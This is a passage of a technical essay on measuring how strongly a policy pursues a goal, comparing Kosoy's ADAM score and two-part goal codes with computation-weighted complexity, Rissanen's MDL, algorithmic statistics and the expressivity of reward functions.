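With c = 500 and k = 4, the score can't exceed 1,002 bits, even if the optimiser has a goal that takes ten million bits to state and pursues it almost as well as AIXI would. AIXI with the same goal has an infinite score. The commenter offered this as a heuristic argument and acknowledged that the assumption might fail for some goals. Programs that run for more than A(k, k) steps before halting could also be exceptions, but the commenter thought it would be strange if ADAM worked only because of them.

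A similar exchange concerned much smaller systems. A policy that runs on a machine with n internal states has a complexity of at most about n log n, because the machine's table must list a next state for every combination of state and observation. Kosoy asked whether the ADAM scores of such policies can grow in proportion to n. A second commenter proposed a rival policy that tries every machine up to a size limit and imitates the best one. Because that limit can again be a huge number with a short description, the scores would then grow more slowly than any unbounded function that a program can compute.

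Kosoy replied that no program can measure the machines' performance, because that would require computing with the Solomonoff prior. She added that if the utility function depends on only finitely many time steps, its optimal policy has finite complexity, which bounds the score. So small machines can score high only because nobody can carry out the comparison that would reveal a simpler program that performs as well. That seems a poor basis for judging how strongly a machine pursues a goal.

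Kosoy agreed that the argument about explicit optimisers was important and said she already knew of the problem. She expects unbounded ADAM, the version that ignores computing resources, to be only a toy model. A more realistic version would replace K with a measure that accounts for those resources, such as C from her 2020 note.

### Charging for computation

To calculate C, one starts with a program that outputs a logic circuit. At every step the circuit takes in the latest observation and the contents of the system's memory, and it produces an action and the new contents of the memory. C adds up five quantities, each multiplied by a price:

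- the length of the program, at a price of 1
- the logarithm of the circuit's size, which stands for the time each step takes
- the memory needed to run the circuit
- the logarithm of the time the program takes to produce the circuit
- the memory the program needs while it does so

In machine learning, producing the circuit corresponds to training, and running it to using the trained system. Kosoy uses logarithms of time so that a brute-force search through all n-bit strings, which takes about 2^n steps, adds about as much complexity as storing an n-bit answer. An explicit optimiser with a search limit of A(4, 4) no longer has low complexity, because the logarithm of A(4, 4) is itself far too large to write out.

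Factoring large numbers illustrates the difference between stating a goal and achieving it. Consider a policy that receives a 2,048-bit product of two primes and answers with the primes, smaller one first. RSA encryption commonly uses numbers of this size, and its security depends on their being hard to factor. A utility function can check an answer by multiplying the two primes, which takes about 2^20 elementary steps by the schoolbook method. Simulating the environment also takes little compute, since it only requires choosing two primes and multiplying them.

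Finding the primes takes far longer. Trial division needs only a few lines of code but takes up to 2^1,024 steps. The number field sieve, the fastest known method on ordinary computers for numbers of this kind, needs a much longer program but takes far fewer steps. In September 2026 a team at the AI company Cognition used it to factor RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, with about 4,900 days of GPU time, according to *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026). *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit number at 74 bits of security, meaning factoring it takes about as much work as trying 2^74 encryption keys.

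Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored an 896-bit number with help from Anthropic's model Claude (Weis, *RSA-896*, 2026). That took ten days and about 30 years of graphics-processor time (Eisele, *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, 2026). Both runs used the existing sieve, and a 2,048-bit number is still out of reach by a factor of about 10^11. That factor adds about 37 bits to the 74, making about 111. A rumour that Anthropic had found a way to break RSA was false. Anthropic's 30 November paper was about theoretical attacks on post-quantum algorithms (Ferreira, *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies*, 2026).

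The table below compares the totals for three factoring methods with the total for the goal. The program lengths are illustrative guesses, and the penalty is the amount added to the total for each doubling of the running time. The totals leave out memory and the time needed to produce the circuit. Pollard's rho has a short program but takes about 2^512 steps when both primes have 1,024 bits.

| | Program (bits) | log₂ of steps | Cost at price 0 | Cost at price 1 | Cost at price 100 |
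|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 200 | 1,024 | 200 | 1,224 | 102,600 |
| Pollard's rho | 300 | 512 | 300 | 812 | 51,500 |
| Number field sieve | 20,000 | 111 | 20,000 | 20,111 | 31,100 |
| Checking an answer (the goal) | 100 | 20 | 100 | 120 | 2,100 |

The saving is at most the lowest bit count of any method minus the bit count of the goal. If everything except program length has a weight of 0, this limit is 100 bits, which is small enough for a change of language to eliminate. The limit is 692 bits at a weight of 1 and 29,000 bits at a weight of 100. How the policy finds the factors doesn't matter, because every policy that always answers correctly has the same at-least-as-good set.

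These savings are upper limits, since nobody has proved that factoring is hard and someone may find a faster method. The limits also depend on the kind of computer. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) estimates that a quantum computer with about a million physical qubits could factor a 2,048-bit number in under three days, using about 3 billion Toffoli gates, a basic but resource-intensive quantum operation. Nobody has demonstrated this on hardware. If C counted those gates as steps and each doubling of running time added one bit, the running time would contribute about 31.5 bits, compared with 111 for the sieve.

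Counting running time can save many bits only if the goal is much easier to check than to achieve. If P equalled NP, a computer could quickly find any answer that it can quickly check. Finding an n-bit answer would take at most about n^k steps for some fixed k. If each doubling of the running time counts as one bit, this would add only k log₂ n bits, or 11k bits for a 2,048-bit answer. Kosoy's agenda mentions recent research that connects the difficulty of computing a time-limited form of Kolmogorov complexity with the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate for such a function.

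### What happens to degenerate goals

The factoring goal is a degenerate utility function. Each number has only one correct answer, so the function rewards doing exactly what the policy does. It still saves bits, because the answer can be checked without working it out again. Most policies' outputs can't be checked this way. A function that rewards agreement with such a policy has to run the policy, so it takes about as many bits to describe as the policy does.

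Kosoy's 2020 definition rules out degenerate utility functions because they are as complex as the policies they reward, but this works only if the measure of a utility function's complexity also counts computing time. For example, suppose a device runs a 200-bit program that answers each question by scrambling it 2^60 times, for no purpose. At 100 bits for each doubling of running time, the time adds 6,000 bits to the policy's complexity. If the sender measured policies by C, which counts time, but utility functions by K, which doesn't, then the utility function "agree with this program" would take little more than 200 bits to state. It would save nearly 6,000 bits if there is no quicker way to get the same answers. If C is used for both, the function takes about 6,200 bits and saves nothing.

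### Whether these are still bits

Under C, the baseline gives a policy π a probability of about 2^−C(π), so naming it directly takes C(π) bits. But 200 bits are enough to send the trial-division program to someone with a computer and unlimited time. With a time penalty of 1, the baseline uses 812 bits for the same policy because it deliberately gives slow policies long codewords. The two-part code is shorter than the baseline's codeword, but not shorter than the shortest program.

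Such a baseline makes sense if whatever produces policies has limited computation. Leonid Levin's universal search, for example, runs all programs in parallel and gives a program of L bits a 2^−L share of the time. A program that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2^L × t steps in total, a number whose base-2 logarithm is L + log₂ t. An object's Levin complexity, Kt, is the lowest value of this sum among programs that produce the object. Kt resembles C with a weight of 1 on time and 0 on memory. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, mentions that a variant of Kt accurately captured how difficult people found the number and letter series in IQ-style tests.

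With this kind of baseline, a saving of k bits means the search would take about 2^k times as long to find a policy this good as to find a program for the goal. Evolution and neural network training are also constrained by computation, but neither tries programs in order of length and time. How heavily to weight computation in those cases is an empirical question, and the factoring example shows how much the result depends on that weight.

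Kosoy's agenda, which she has revised since 2023, still defines ADAM with Kolmogorov complexity. She leaves for later a version that uses what she calls a frugal universal prior, which would replace the Solomonoff prior and account for computational limits. In her 2020 note, she also left open how much computation a policy's score would require, even when its program is known.

Restricting the language in which policies are written can avoid some of these difficulties. Hernández-Orallo did this to measure the difficulty of environments. He considered an environment easy if many simple policies do well in it, and difficult otherwise, an idea close to the first term of ADAM. He wrote policies in a small, purpose-built language, estimated each one's complexity by compressing its program, and examined how reward varied with complexity. His test environments were one-dimensional cellular automata,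 rows of cells that change according to simple rules, with agents added.

If the policy language is small, it may have no short program for finding the best policy, or no such program at all. A goal can then save many bits even if the receiver is an ordinary computer, because the computer can run a search that the policy language can't express. But the language for utility functions must be restricted too. If it is richer than the policy language, the degenerate function can again exploit patterns that the baseline misses, as it did for the robot that always turned right.

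## How does this compare with Rissanen's model selection?

Hernández-Orallo replaced the general-purpose programming language with a smaller one so that he could measure complexity in practice. Statisticians had already done the same. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed treating the shortest program that prints the data as the best hypothesis about it, and Grünwald (2007), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle*, presents practical MDL as a scaled-down version of that idea. The description language has to be weak enough for a computer to find the shortest description, so the method misses some regularities.

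### From classifying seals to modelling time series

Ten years before Rissanen's paper, Wallace and Boulton (1968), in *An information measure for classification*, used message length to sort things into classes. One of their test cases was measurements from six species of fur seal. A sender could transmit every seal's measurements directly, or describe a few classes and then state each seal's class and how far the seal deviates from the class average. Wallace and Boulton proposed that the best classification is the one that gives the briefest record of all the measurements.

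Adding classes always shortens the part of the message about individual seals, so only the length of the class descriptions limits the number of classes. The sender has to include these descriptions because the receiver doesn't know the distribution of measurements beforehand. The goal code has to include its threshold for the same reason.

Wallace and Boulton also worked out how precisely to state each class average. If a measurement has standard deviation σ within a class of n seals, the sender should round the average to steps of σ√(12/n). For a standard deviation of 10 mm and 1,200 seals, the steps are 1 mm. With 4,800 seals the steps are 0.5 mm, and stating the average takes one more bit. The number of bits needed to state each average therefore grows as ½ log₂ n.

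This approach became known as minimum message length. Wallace and Georgeff (1983) extended it to theories of any kind in *A General Objective for Inductive Inference*. They defined an explanation as two binary strings, one that specifies a theory and one that specifies how well the theory fits the data.

Rissanen's *Modeling by Shortest Data Description* (1978) applied description length to time series. For a model that forecasts each day's temperature from the previous few days, minimising the description length determines how many previous days the model should use and the coefficient for each. Using another day always improves the fit, but with 1,000 days of data, each extra coefficient adds about 5 bits plus a constant to the description. It is worth including only if it shortens the record of forecasting errors by more than that. According to Grünwald, Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov's work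 and on Hirotugu Akaike's earlier criterion for choosing models, but didn't know of Solomonoff's work.

### Matching the pieces

The goal code has the same structure:

| | Classifying seals | Forecasting temperature | Describing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All the measurements | The observed series | The policy π |
| Model | The number of classes | The number of past days used | The utility function U |
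| Fitted values | Averages and spreads of the classes | Coefficients | The threshold |
| Residual | Each seal's class and deviations | Forecasting errors | The index |

Grünwald distinguishes a point hypothesis, which is a single probability distribution, from a model, which is a set of distributions of the same form. A utility function with a fixed threshold is a point hypothesis, because it assigns a probability to every policy. The utility function with all its possible thresholds is a model. Inferring a goal is therefore model selection. The sender also has to state the threshold, but it is a fitted value of little interest in itself.

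The two methods are less alike in their data. Rissanen's data are a sample of growing size n. The residual takes a number of bits proportional to n, while the description of a fixed model grows only as log n, so with enough data it hardly matters which reasonable language is used to describe the models. A policy is a single object, so if an awkward language adds 100 bits to a goal's description, no growing sample makes those bits negligible.

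A longer task can serve as a larger sample. If the robot came to a thousand forks and turned right at 900 of them, counting right turns would have a g of about 535 bits on the uniform baseline, compared with 12.3 bits for 18 right turns out of twenty. The goal would still take about 5 bits to state. But the policy for a thousand forks is different from the policy for twenty, and it may not turn right as often.

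Grünwald justifies MDL partly by how well the chosen model predicts new data, and he notes that this requires new and old data to come from the same source. A complete policy already specifies what the system does after every possible history, so there is no further data of that kind to predict. People usually want to use a goal to predict something else, such as what the watering device would do if somebody gave it a better sensor. That device would have a different policy, and MDL theory doesn't cover how the two policies are related.

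### One-part codes

Two-part codes waste some of their codewords. For the goal of counting right turns, the sender could describe the robot's list of turns with the threshold at 18, 17 or any lower score. The message with the threshold at 18 is the shortest, so the sender never needs the others, but they still take up codeword space. Grünwald calls such a code incomplete, meaning that some other code is never longer and sometimes shorter.

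From 1984 Rissanen avoided this with one-part codes, while Wallace kept to two-part messages. A one-part code combines all the distributions in a model into a single distribution, which should give the data a high probability whenever some member of the model does. Grünwald and Roos describe several ways to do this. A Bayesian mixture takes a weighted average of the members. Normalised maximum likelihood (NML) takes the highest probability that any member gives to each possible data set, then divides by the sum of these maxima so that the results sum to one. The NML code is longer than the best-fitting member's code by the same number of bits on every data set, and no other code has a smaller worst-case excess.

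For the goal of counting right turns, the highest probability that any threshold gives to a list is ξ(π)/ξ(S), because the smallest set that contains the list gives it the largest share. These maximum probabilities are the weights that added up to 8.05 for the robot, so NML divides by 8.05, which adds 3.0 bits to the description length. MDL theorists call the logarithm of this sum the model's complexity, which measures how well the model can fit arbitrary data by adjusting its parameters. The correction missing from Kosoy's formula is therefore the complexity of the goal's range of thresholds, which is zero for the constant utility function.

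The table compares three codes for the robot's turns once the receiver knows the goal. The two-part code and the mixture give all 21 thresholds equal weight.

| Code | Bits for 18 right turns | Bits for 10 right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Two-part | 12.1 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian mixture | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| NML | 10.7 | 22.2 |

Both one-part codes give shorter descriptions than the two-part code, but neither is shorter than the other on every list. Grünwald and Roos allow a code's probabilities to add up to less than one, because that only wastes space, but not to more than one. By that standard, Kosoy's weights aren't an MDL method, but they become one once each goal's code length includes the bits needed to encode its thresholds.

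If there are infinitely many policies, the sum may be infinite and NML undefined. The same happens for many standard statistical models, including the normal distribution with an unknown mean. The usual remedy is to multiply each member's probability by a weight, called a luckiness function, before taking the maximum. In the goal code, the codeword for the whole number n supplies this weight, which is smaller for thresholds that take more bits to state.

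Grünwald and Roos explain that a luckiness function determines for which data a statistician will be lucky and get good results from a small sample. It need not express a belief. We can read 2^−K(U) in the same way, so that a little evidence is enough to support a simple goal and a complicated one needs more, without assuming that most agents have simple goals. A Bayesian who uses 2^−K(U) as a prior makes the stronger claim that simple goals are more probable.

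### Averaging over goals

A mixture can also replace the choice of a goal. Kosoy's g′ corresponds to a two-part code, since it uses only the best goal and environment prior. Her g″ is the mixture version, which averages over all goals and environment priors. The best goal contributes one term to the average and the other terms can't be negative, so g″ is at least g′, up to a constant. The mixture code is therefore never longer than the two-part code by more than that constant, but it doesn't select a goal. Like g′, g″ omits the bits needed to specify thresholds.

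Suppose each of twenty candidate goals counts right turns at nineteen forks and ignores the remaining one. Stating one of these goals takes 5 bits for the general form and 4.3 bits for the fork to ignore. The best two goals ignore a fork where the robot turned left. For each of these, 40 lists do at least as well as the robot's, so the goal saves 5.4 bits and has a weight of 41. Each of the other eighteen goals has 382 such lists and a weight of 4.3. The total weight is 159, so the mixture saves 7.3 bits, almost exactly as much as counting the right turns at all twenty forks. No single goal has more than 26% of the weight.

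In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) regard keeping many explanations, weighted by their plausibility, as a strength of Bayesian inference over trying to identify just one. This mixture is better for predicting the next turn.

Kosoy leaves open whether g′ and g″ always agree up to a constant. The coding theorem settles the corresponding question for ordinary programs. The proof works by listing programs as they halt and assigning a short codeword to any object that has accumulated a lot of probability. This method doesn't carry over directly to goals. If many goals suit a policy, it might produce a short program for the policy, but g′ requires a simple goal that suits the policy. With a Solomonoff prior over environments, no program can even check exactly which goals suit the policy.

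### How often would luck produce a saving?

Any policy, even one drawn at random from the baseline distribution ξ with no goal involved, will happen to serve some goal well if we search through enough goals. Counting the length of the goal's description compensates for this search.

Begin with one utility function U. If g(π|U) is at least m bits, the policy's at-least-as-good set has a baseline probability of at most 2^−m. The at-least-as-good sets for U are nested, so all the policies for which this is true have a total probability of at most 2^−m. A saving of at least k bits requires g(π|U) to be at least K(U) + k, which therefore has a probability of at most 2^−(K(U) + k). The probability that this happens for at least one utility function is no more than the sum of the separate probabilities:

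Pr(some U saves at least k bits) ≤ Σ 2^−(K(U) + k) = 2^−k × Σ 2^−K(U) ≤ 2^−k.

The last step uses the Kraft inequality. The bound holds even if an observer studies the policy first and then tries every possible goal, as long as the observer fixes the language and the baseline in advance.

For the robot, counting right turns saves 7.3 bits before subtracting the bits for the threshold, so the bound is one in 155. With the four kinds of goal in the robot's language, the actual probability is one in 2,485, because a random list saves that much only if it has at least 18 right turns or at least 18 left turns, and only 422 lists do. The bound is loose because the code assigns much of its codeword space to the constant and degenerate functions, which can never save that many bits.

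MDL has a similar result, which Grünwald and Roos call the no-hypercompression inequality. As derived earlier, it limits how often a single rival code can beat the baseline by k bits. The rival's probabilities must add up to at most one, so a code for policies would have to include the threshold. The bound for goals holds even without the threshold because ξ(S) is a p-value, the probability that a random policy would do at least as well.

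The difference matters when combining tests. According to Grünwald and Roos, one can add the savings of proper codes across tests, even if the first result determines whether to run the second test. One can't do this with ordinary p-values. Suppose an observer tests two independently drawn policies on the same goal and adds their values of g. A total of at least 20 bits can occur by chance in about one in 70,000 pairs, which is 15 times the rate of 2^−20. If the observer subtracts the bits needed to encode the threshold from each saving, the probability of a total of at least 20 bits is at most 2^−20.

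Even after chance is ruled out, something other than the goal may explain an agent's behavior. If a robot's steering pulls to the right, it turns right at all twenty forks. Counting right turns then saves 15 bits compared with the uniform baseline, which would happen by chance less than once in 32,768 draws. The turns aren't due to chance, but their cause is a steering fault rather than a goal. The saving would be the same if the robot were heading downhill and every right-hand branch happened to slope down.

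### Can coin tosses produce an agent?

The bound is also relevant to one of Kosoy's conjectures about random policies. Coin tosses can easily produce a complex policy, but Kosoy expects most such policies not to behave like agents. She conjectures that if a program generates a policy using coin tosses, the policy's average ADAM score is at most the program's length, up to a constant.

When g′ replaces ADAM, this follows from the argument above. Suppose the generating program is ℓ bits long, and let ξ be a universal baseline whose random programs can keep tossing coins while they run. For some constant c, a draw from ξ has probability at least 2^−(ℓ + c) of starting with the generating program and then behaving exactly as it does. Any set of policies is therefore at most 2^(ℓ + c) times as probable under the generator as under ξ.

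The bound on luck holds for g′ because the codewords for pairs of a goal and an environment prior also satisfy the Kraft inequality. Under ξ, the probability that g′ is at least k is at most 2^−k, so under the generator it is at most 2^(ℓ + c − k). The probability that g′ exceeds ℓ + c by j bits or more is therefore at most 2^−j, and the average of g′ is at most ℓ + c + 1.44.

This doesn't prove the conjecture for ADAM, which can be larger than g′. If the two agree up to a constant, the conjecture is true.

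### What a larger sample would guarantee

Statisticians have proved that two-part codes work under certain conditions. Grünwald and Roos trace these results to a 1991 paper by Andrew Barron and Thomas Cover. In the basic case, the data are independent draws from one of the distributions the code can describe. As the sample grows, the distribution that gives the shortest message approaches the true one in Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only if they are the same.

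Applying this to goals would require many policies. For example, a factory could make each robot by drawing a list of turns at random from the 211 with at least 18 right turns. The sender would state the goal and the threshold once, then an index for each robot. If the original robot is among them, a rival goal that counts right turns at only the first ten forks makes each index at least 5.7 bits longer. Even if a strange language made the rival goal 100 bits shorter to state, the correct goal would give the shorter message after 18 robots, though the rival would give the shorter message for the original robot alone.

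The theorem also requires codewords for hypotheses to be slightly longer than the Kraft inequality requires. For some number η below 1, the sum of 2^−ηL over all hypotheses must be finite, where L is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. Kolmogorov complexity doesn't meet this condition. A program can specify a utility function by m arbitrary bits, using about m + 2 log₂ m bits plus a constant. There are 2^m such functions, and together they add at least about 2^((1 − η)m − 2η log₂ m) to the sum, up to a constant factor. This grows without limit as m increases. Making the codeword for every goal 10% longer, so that a 300-bit goal takes 330 bits, solves the problem.

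Later work by Tong Zhang, and by Grünwald and Nishant Mehta, weakened the conditions. Grünwald and Mehta showed that a general MDL estimator converges if an η-dependent version of the model's complexity grows more slowly than the sample size. Grünwald and Roos call it ironic that this condition is sufficient for any η below 1 but not for η = 1, the value that would fit MDL best.

All of these theorems concern the distribution over the data, so if two utility functions give the same distribution over policies, a larger sample won't distinguish them. Other theorems show that MDL eventually selects the smallest model that contains the true distribution. They cover many standard families, such as the normal and Poisson distributions. The distributions in the goal code are less regular, because moving the threshold changes which policies are possible.

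Rissanen didn't want his method to depend on a true distribution. In his foreword to Grünwald's book, he writes that the aim is to find a good explanation of the data, not to estimate a "true" mechanism that generated it. Grünwald says that MDL prefers simple models for small samples because they tend to predict better, even though they are often false. Someone who wants to know an agent's actual goal needs more than either of them offers.

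### When every hypothesis is false

Each hypothesis in the goal code is that the policy is a random draw from an at-least-as-good set. Almost no real agent arises this way, so all of the hypotheses are probably false, including the one with the correct goal. Statisticians call this misspecification. One might expect MDL to select the most useful of the false hypotheses, since its rationale doesn't require any of them to be true.

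MDL sometimes fails to choose the best model available, as Grünwald and Roos report. Grünwald and John Langford constructed an infinite list of models in which one was closest to the true distribution and gave the best predictions, yet MDL kept choosing a worse one however large the sample became. Their example was artificial, but Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen later found the same failure in ordinary linear regression. They also showed that with a finite list, MDL eventually chooses the best model but may choose arbitrarily bad ones even for fairly large samples. Rianne de Heide found the problem in some real data sets.

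The failures arise because the no-hypercompression inequality, which ensures that other distributions rarely give a much shorter code than the true one, no longer applies when the true distribution isn't on the list. A bad hypothesis can then often give a code many bits shorter than the best available hypothesis does. The proposed remedy is to raise the probability that each hypothesis gives the data to a power η below 1. This counts each bit of the residual as only η bits, so a complicated hypothesis has to fit the data better to make up for its longer description.

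In the goal code, this replaces the saving with ηg(π|U) − K(U). Setting η to 1/1.1 ranks goals in the same order as increasing K(U) by 10%, so one adjustment can serve both purposes. The adjustment can also change which goal saves the most. "Turn right except at the fifth and thirteenth forks" takes about 12.6 bits to state and has a g of 20 bits, so it saves 7.4 bits, while counting right turns saves 7.3. With K(U) increased by 10%, the savings are 6.2 and 6.8 bits, and the two left turns count as lapses instead of part of the goal.

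Grünwald and van Ommen's "Safe Bayesian" algorithm learns a suitable η from the data, which ordinary Bayesian and MDL methods can't do. But a single policy provides no sample to learn from, so the code's designer has to choose η.

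## Does the code separate the goal from the policy's other regularities?

A delivery robot passes through 1,000 junctions and turns left or right at each. At 300 junctions, it always takes the branch that leads past a parcel. At another 300, the branches are identical corridors that soon rejoin, and the robot always keeps left. Its builder chose the turns at the other 400 by tossing a coin. The parcel pattern and the keep-left pattern each determine 300 turns, so each shortens the description by about the same amount, even though most people would call collecting parcels the robot's goal and keeping left a habit.

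### Describing an object by a set that contains it

Algorithmic statistics studies how to divide an object's description into structure and noise. *Algorithmic Statistics* (Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, 2001) develops the theory and attributes the main idea to a proposal Andrei Kolmogorov made at a 1973 conference in Tallinn. A two-part description first specifies a finite set S that contains the object, then gives the object's index in S. The two parts take K(S) and log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members of S. The goal code has the same form when the baseline is uniform, with the at-least-as-good set as S.

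The object is typical of a good set, so no short description picks it out from the other members. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi, 2004) gives the example of sending a picture of rain over a slow channel. The sender can tell the receiver that the picture shows rain and let the receiver place the drops at random.

Kolmogorov's structure function gives the shortest index available to a sender who spends at most α bits on describing the set:

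h(α) = min log₂|S|, over sets S that contain the object and have K(S) ≤ α.

Suppose the receiver has a map of the delivery robot's junctions, and the possible sets have the following description lengths.

| Set of policies | Bits to describe the set | Bits for the index | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Those that collect every parcel | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Those that keep left in all identical corridors | 40 | 700 | 740 |
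| Those that do both | 70 | 400 | 470 |
| Those that do both and share the first 100 coin tosses | 170 | 300 | 470 |
| This policy alone | 470 | 0 | 470 |

As α grows from 10 to 70, h falls from 1,000 to 400. Beyond 70, each extra bit spent on the set removes only one bit from the index, because the sender is just moving coin tosses from the index into the description of the set. The total stays at 470 bits, about the length of the policy's shortest program. A set that achieves this minimum, up to a constant, is a sufficient statistic, and the simplest such set is the minimal sufficient statistic. For this robot, it is the set of policies that collect every parcel and keep left in all identical corridors.

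This set doesn't give a shorter total length than the set that contains only the robot's policy. Preferring the simplest set among those that give the shortest total length is an additional rule. It separates the patterns from the coin tosses but not the parcels from the habit.

The division is less clear for some other objects. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that h can take essentially any shape within the obvious limits, so some objects have no sufficient statistic much simpler than themselves. No program can compute h in general, though a program can find ever better upper estimates of it. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that the minimal sufficient statistic, which researchers often interpret as an object's "meaningful information", can contain answers to the halting problem and some noise.

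Kolmogorov suggested other ways to classify objects, including one that limits computing resources. Vereshchagin, Semenov and Shen report in *Kolmogorov's last discovery?* (2023) that these approaches all define the same curve in different coordinates, so switching between them is unlikely to reveal which of the robot's patterns is its goal.

### When any set of policies can be a goal

The delivery robot's history includes all 1,000 turns, so a utility function can depend on its entire policy. For any set of policies A, let U_A be the indicator function of A, which is 1 if the robot's list of turns belongs to A and 0 otherwise. If the robot's policy is in A, it scores 1, so its at-least-as-good set is A.

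Stating U_A takes K(A) bits plus a constant c. On a uniform baseline over N turns, the saving is therefore

N − log₂|A| − K(A) − c = N − [K(A) + log₂|A|] − c.

The expression in brackets is the length of the two-part description that uses A, so the set that gives the shortest description saves the most bits. Finding the best goal is then the same as finding a sufficient statistic. For the delivery robot, the simplest of the best goals is "collect every parcel and keep left in identical corridors", which saves about 530 bits, compared with 260 for collecting parcels alone. If any function of the policy counts as a possible goal, the code returns a summary of everything regular in the robot's behaviour, and calling that summary a goal adds no information.

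A baseline that favours simple policies doesn't help to distinguish keeping left from collecting parcels. With that baseline, no goal shortens the policy's description by more than a constant number of bits in a computable environment.

Gács and colleagues discuss a similar problem with paintings. The relevant information might be the scene, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests the viewer. They conclude that algorithmic statistics gives little insight into what data mean unless background information first narrows the range of models.

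A two-part code can be restricted so that its only permitted models are sets of strings with a given number of 1s. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses this kind of description, stating the number of 1s and then the string's index among strings of the same length with that many. For the string 1010…10 with a thousand digits, the index takes about 995 bits, although a very short program can print the string. This is poor compression, but a goal code needs the same limitation. To leave an agent's habits out of the goal, the permitted utility functions must be unable to express them.

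### What expected utility rules out

Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to one of two junctions, where it makes a single turn. Its policy specifies a turn for each junction, but no history includes both. Its score is

½U₁(a₁) + ½U₂(a₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are its turns at the two junctions. The indicator function of a set of policies may not be available, because a utility function can't examine the whole policy at once.

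The four policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where L means left and R means right. LL and RR have the same total score as LR and RL, because both sums contain the same four terms. If LL and RR both reach some threshold, at least one of LR and RL must reach it too. So no utility function can have {LL, RR} as an at-least-as-good set, and "turn the same way at both junctions" can't be the goal.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, give the mirror image of this example, in which the acceptable policies are LR and RL. They study Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They also show that no such reward can make the four policies that always move in one direction across a grid better than all others.

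Of the 15 non-empty sets of policies for two junctions, 13 can be at-least-as-good sets, but only 9 can be the set of best policies. For example, "turn right at least once" allows LR, RL and RR. These can't all be best without LL, because if all three had the same score, LL would have it too. With a threshold below the best score, the set can include all three while RR scores higher than the other two.

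As the number of junctions grows, the share of sets that a utility function can pick out falls quickly. With four junctions, a utility function can pick out 1,882 of the 65,536 sets, counting the empty set. With twenty, it can pick out at most 2^400 of 2^1,048,576. But most of the excluded sets have no short description, so they would never have been attractive goals. Keeping left in identical corridors can still be a goal, since a utility function can give a point for each left turn.

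Abel and colleagues tested 200 random sets of policies for each setting in small environments. Reward functions could express fewer of the sets when the policies within them differed more. Habits with occasional lapses correspond to sets of similar policies, which reward functions are more likely to be able to express.

Expected utility does exclude patterns in decisions that never arise. The watering device's best policy never reaches most of its table entries, so the index has to encode any pattern in those entries. This also discards some evidence that people would use. If a device would rescue the plant after an error it never makes, expected utility doesn't count that as evidence about its goal.

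The restriction also excludes some plausible goals. A judge who will hear only one of two similar cases may want to be someone who would rule the same way in either. Expected utility can't represent this aim, because a history with one ruling doesn't show what the other would have been.

If a robot passes both junctions in a single trip, a utility function can reward matching turns. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) similarly notes that a simple way of constructing the states resolves a counterexample of this kind. Using more than one score can also remove the restriction. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that rewards with several numbers can characterise every non-degenerate set of deterministic policies. For the two junctions, one score could be right turns at the first junction minus right turns at the second, and the other its negative,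 so that only LL and RR get at least zero on both.

Requiring Markov rewards even when a history covers many decisions would restrict utility functions further, but Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that such rewards can't express many ordinary aims. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Adding up rewards step by step can't in general capture this aversion to risk. A utility function over whole histories can, but allowing such functions also lets "turn the same way every time" count as a goal again.

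Skalse and Abate also discuss the instruction that an agent should always be able to return to where it started. Whether the agent follows this instruction depends on what it could have done, which may not be clear from a record of what it did.

### Rewarding only what the agent observes

Game theorists traditionally assign utilities to the ways a game can end and assume that these utilities determine players' preferences. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* calls this assumption utility-based consequentialism. In a game tree, only one path of moves leads to each ending, so a utility function over endings can still reward particular moves. A stricter rule lets utility depend on the agent's observations but not its actions.

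Under this rule, the delivery robot's utility function can count the parcels the robot sees but can't reward left turns in identical corridors, because both branches produce the same observations. The best available description takes 740 bits instead of 470 and encodes the left-turn habit in the index.

This works only because the corridors look the same. If the left-hand walls were green, "see as many green walls as possible" would be a permitted utility function, and the habit could again be part of the goal. A camera that films the robot's wheels would have the same effect. The rule therefore excludes less as the robot's sensors improve.

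A utility function over observations excludes goals about the actions themselves, such as keeping a promise or performing a dance correctly. Agents can also care about outcomes they never observe. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) describes Alice, who lives in Dominica and gives money to the Against Malaria Foundation to save someone in Africa. She will probably never see the result. If her observations are the same whether or not she donates, a utility function over observations gives her no reason to donate.

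One could instead reward Alice for the good her donation is expected to do, given what she has done and seen. This preserves her expected utility but makes the reward function depend on her actions, which the rule forbids. Kosoy also notes that this substitution makes the reward function more complex, so it would lengthen the statement of her goal in the two-part code.

### Rewarding only the state of the environment

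Kosoy instead assigns reward to the state of the environment, whether or not the agent currently observes it. An instrumental state is defined by the probabilities of all future observations under every course of action the agent might take. If no experiment could distinguish two situations, they count as the same state.

An instrumental reward function gives each of these states a number. It must be continuous, and its value for a random mixture of states must be the average of their values. Kosoy proves that for any such function, the agent could carry out an experiment, starting from the present state, that gives an unbiased estimate of the reward.

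In one of her examples, an agent uses levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. Opening a shutter would reveal the paperclips to the agent but also set off the machinery and ruin them, so the agent has to leave them unseen most of the time. An instrumental reward function can assign value to the unseen paperclips because opening the shutter would reveal them.

For the delivery robot, an instrumental reward function can reward collected parcels but can't reward choosing the left-hand corridor, because the robot's future observations will be the same whichever corridor it took. The function also can't reward agreement with a list of past turns if those turns have left no trace.

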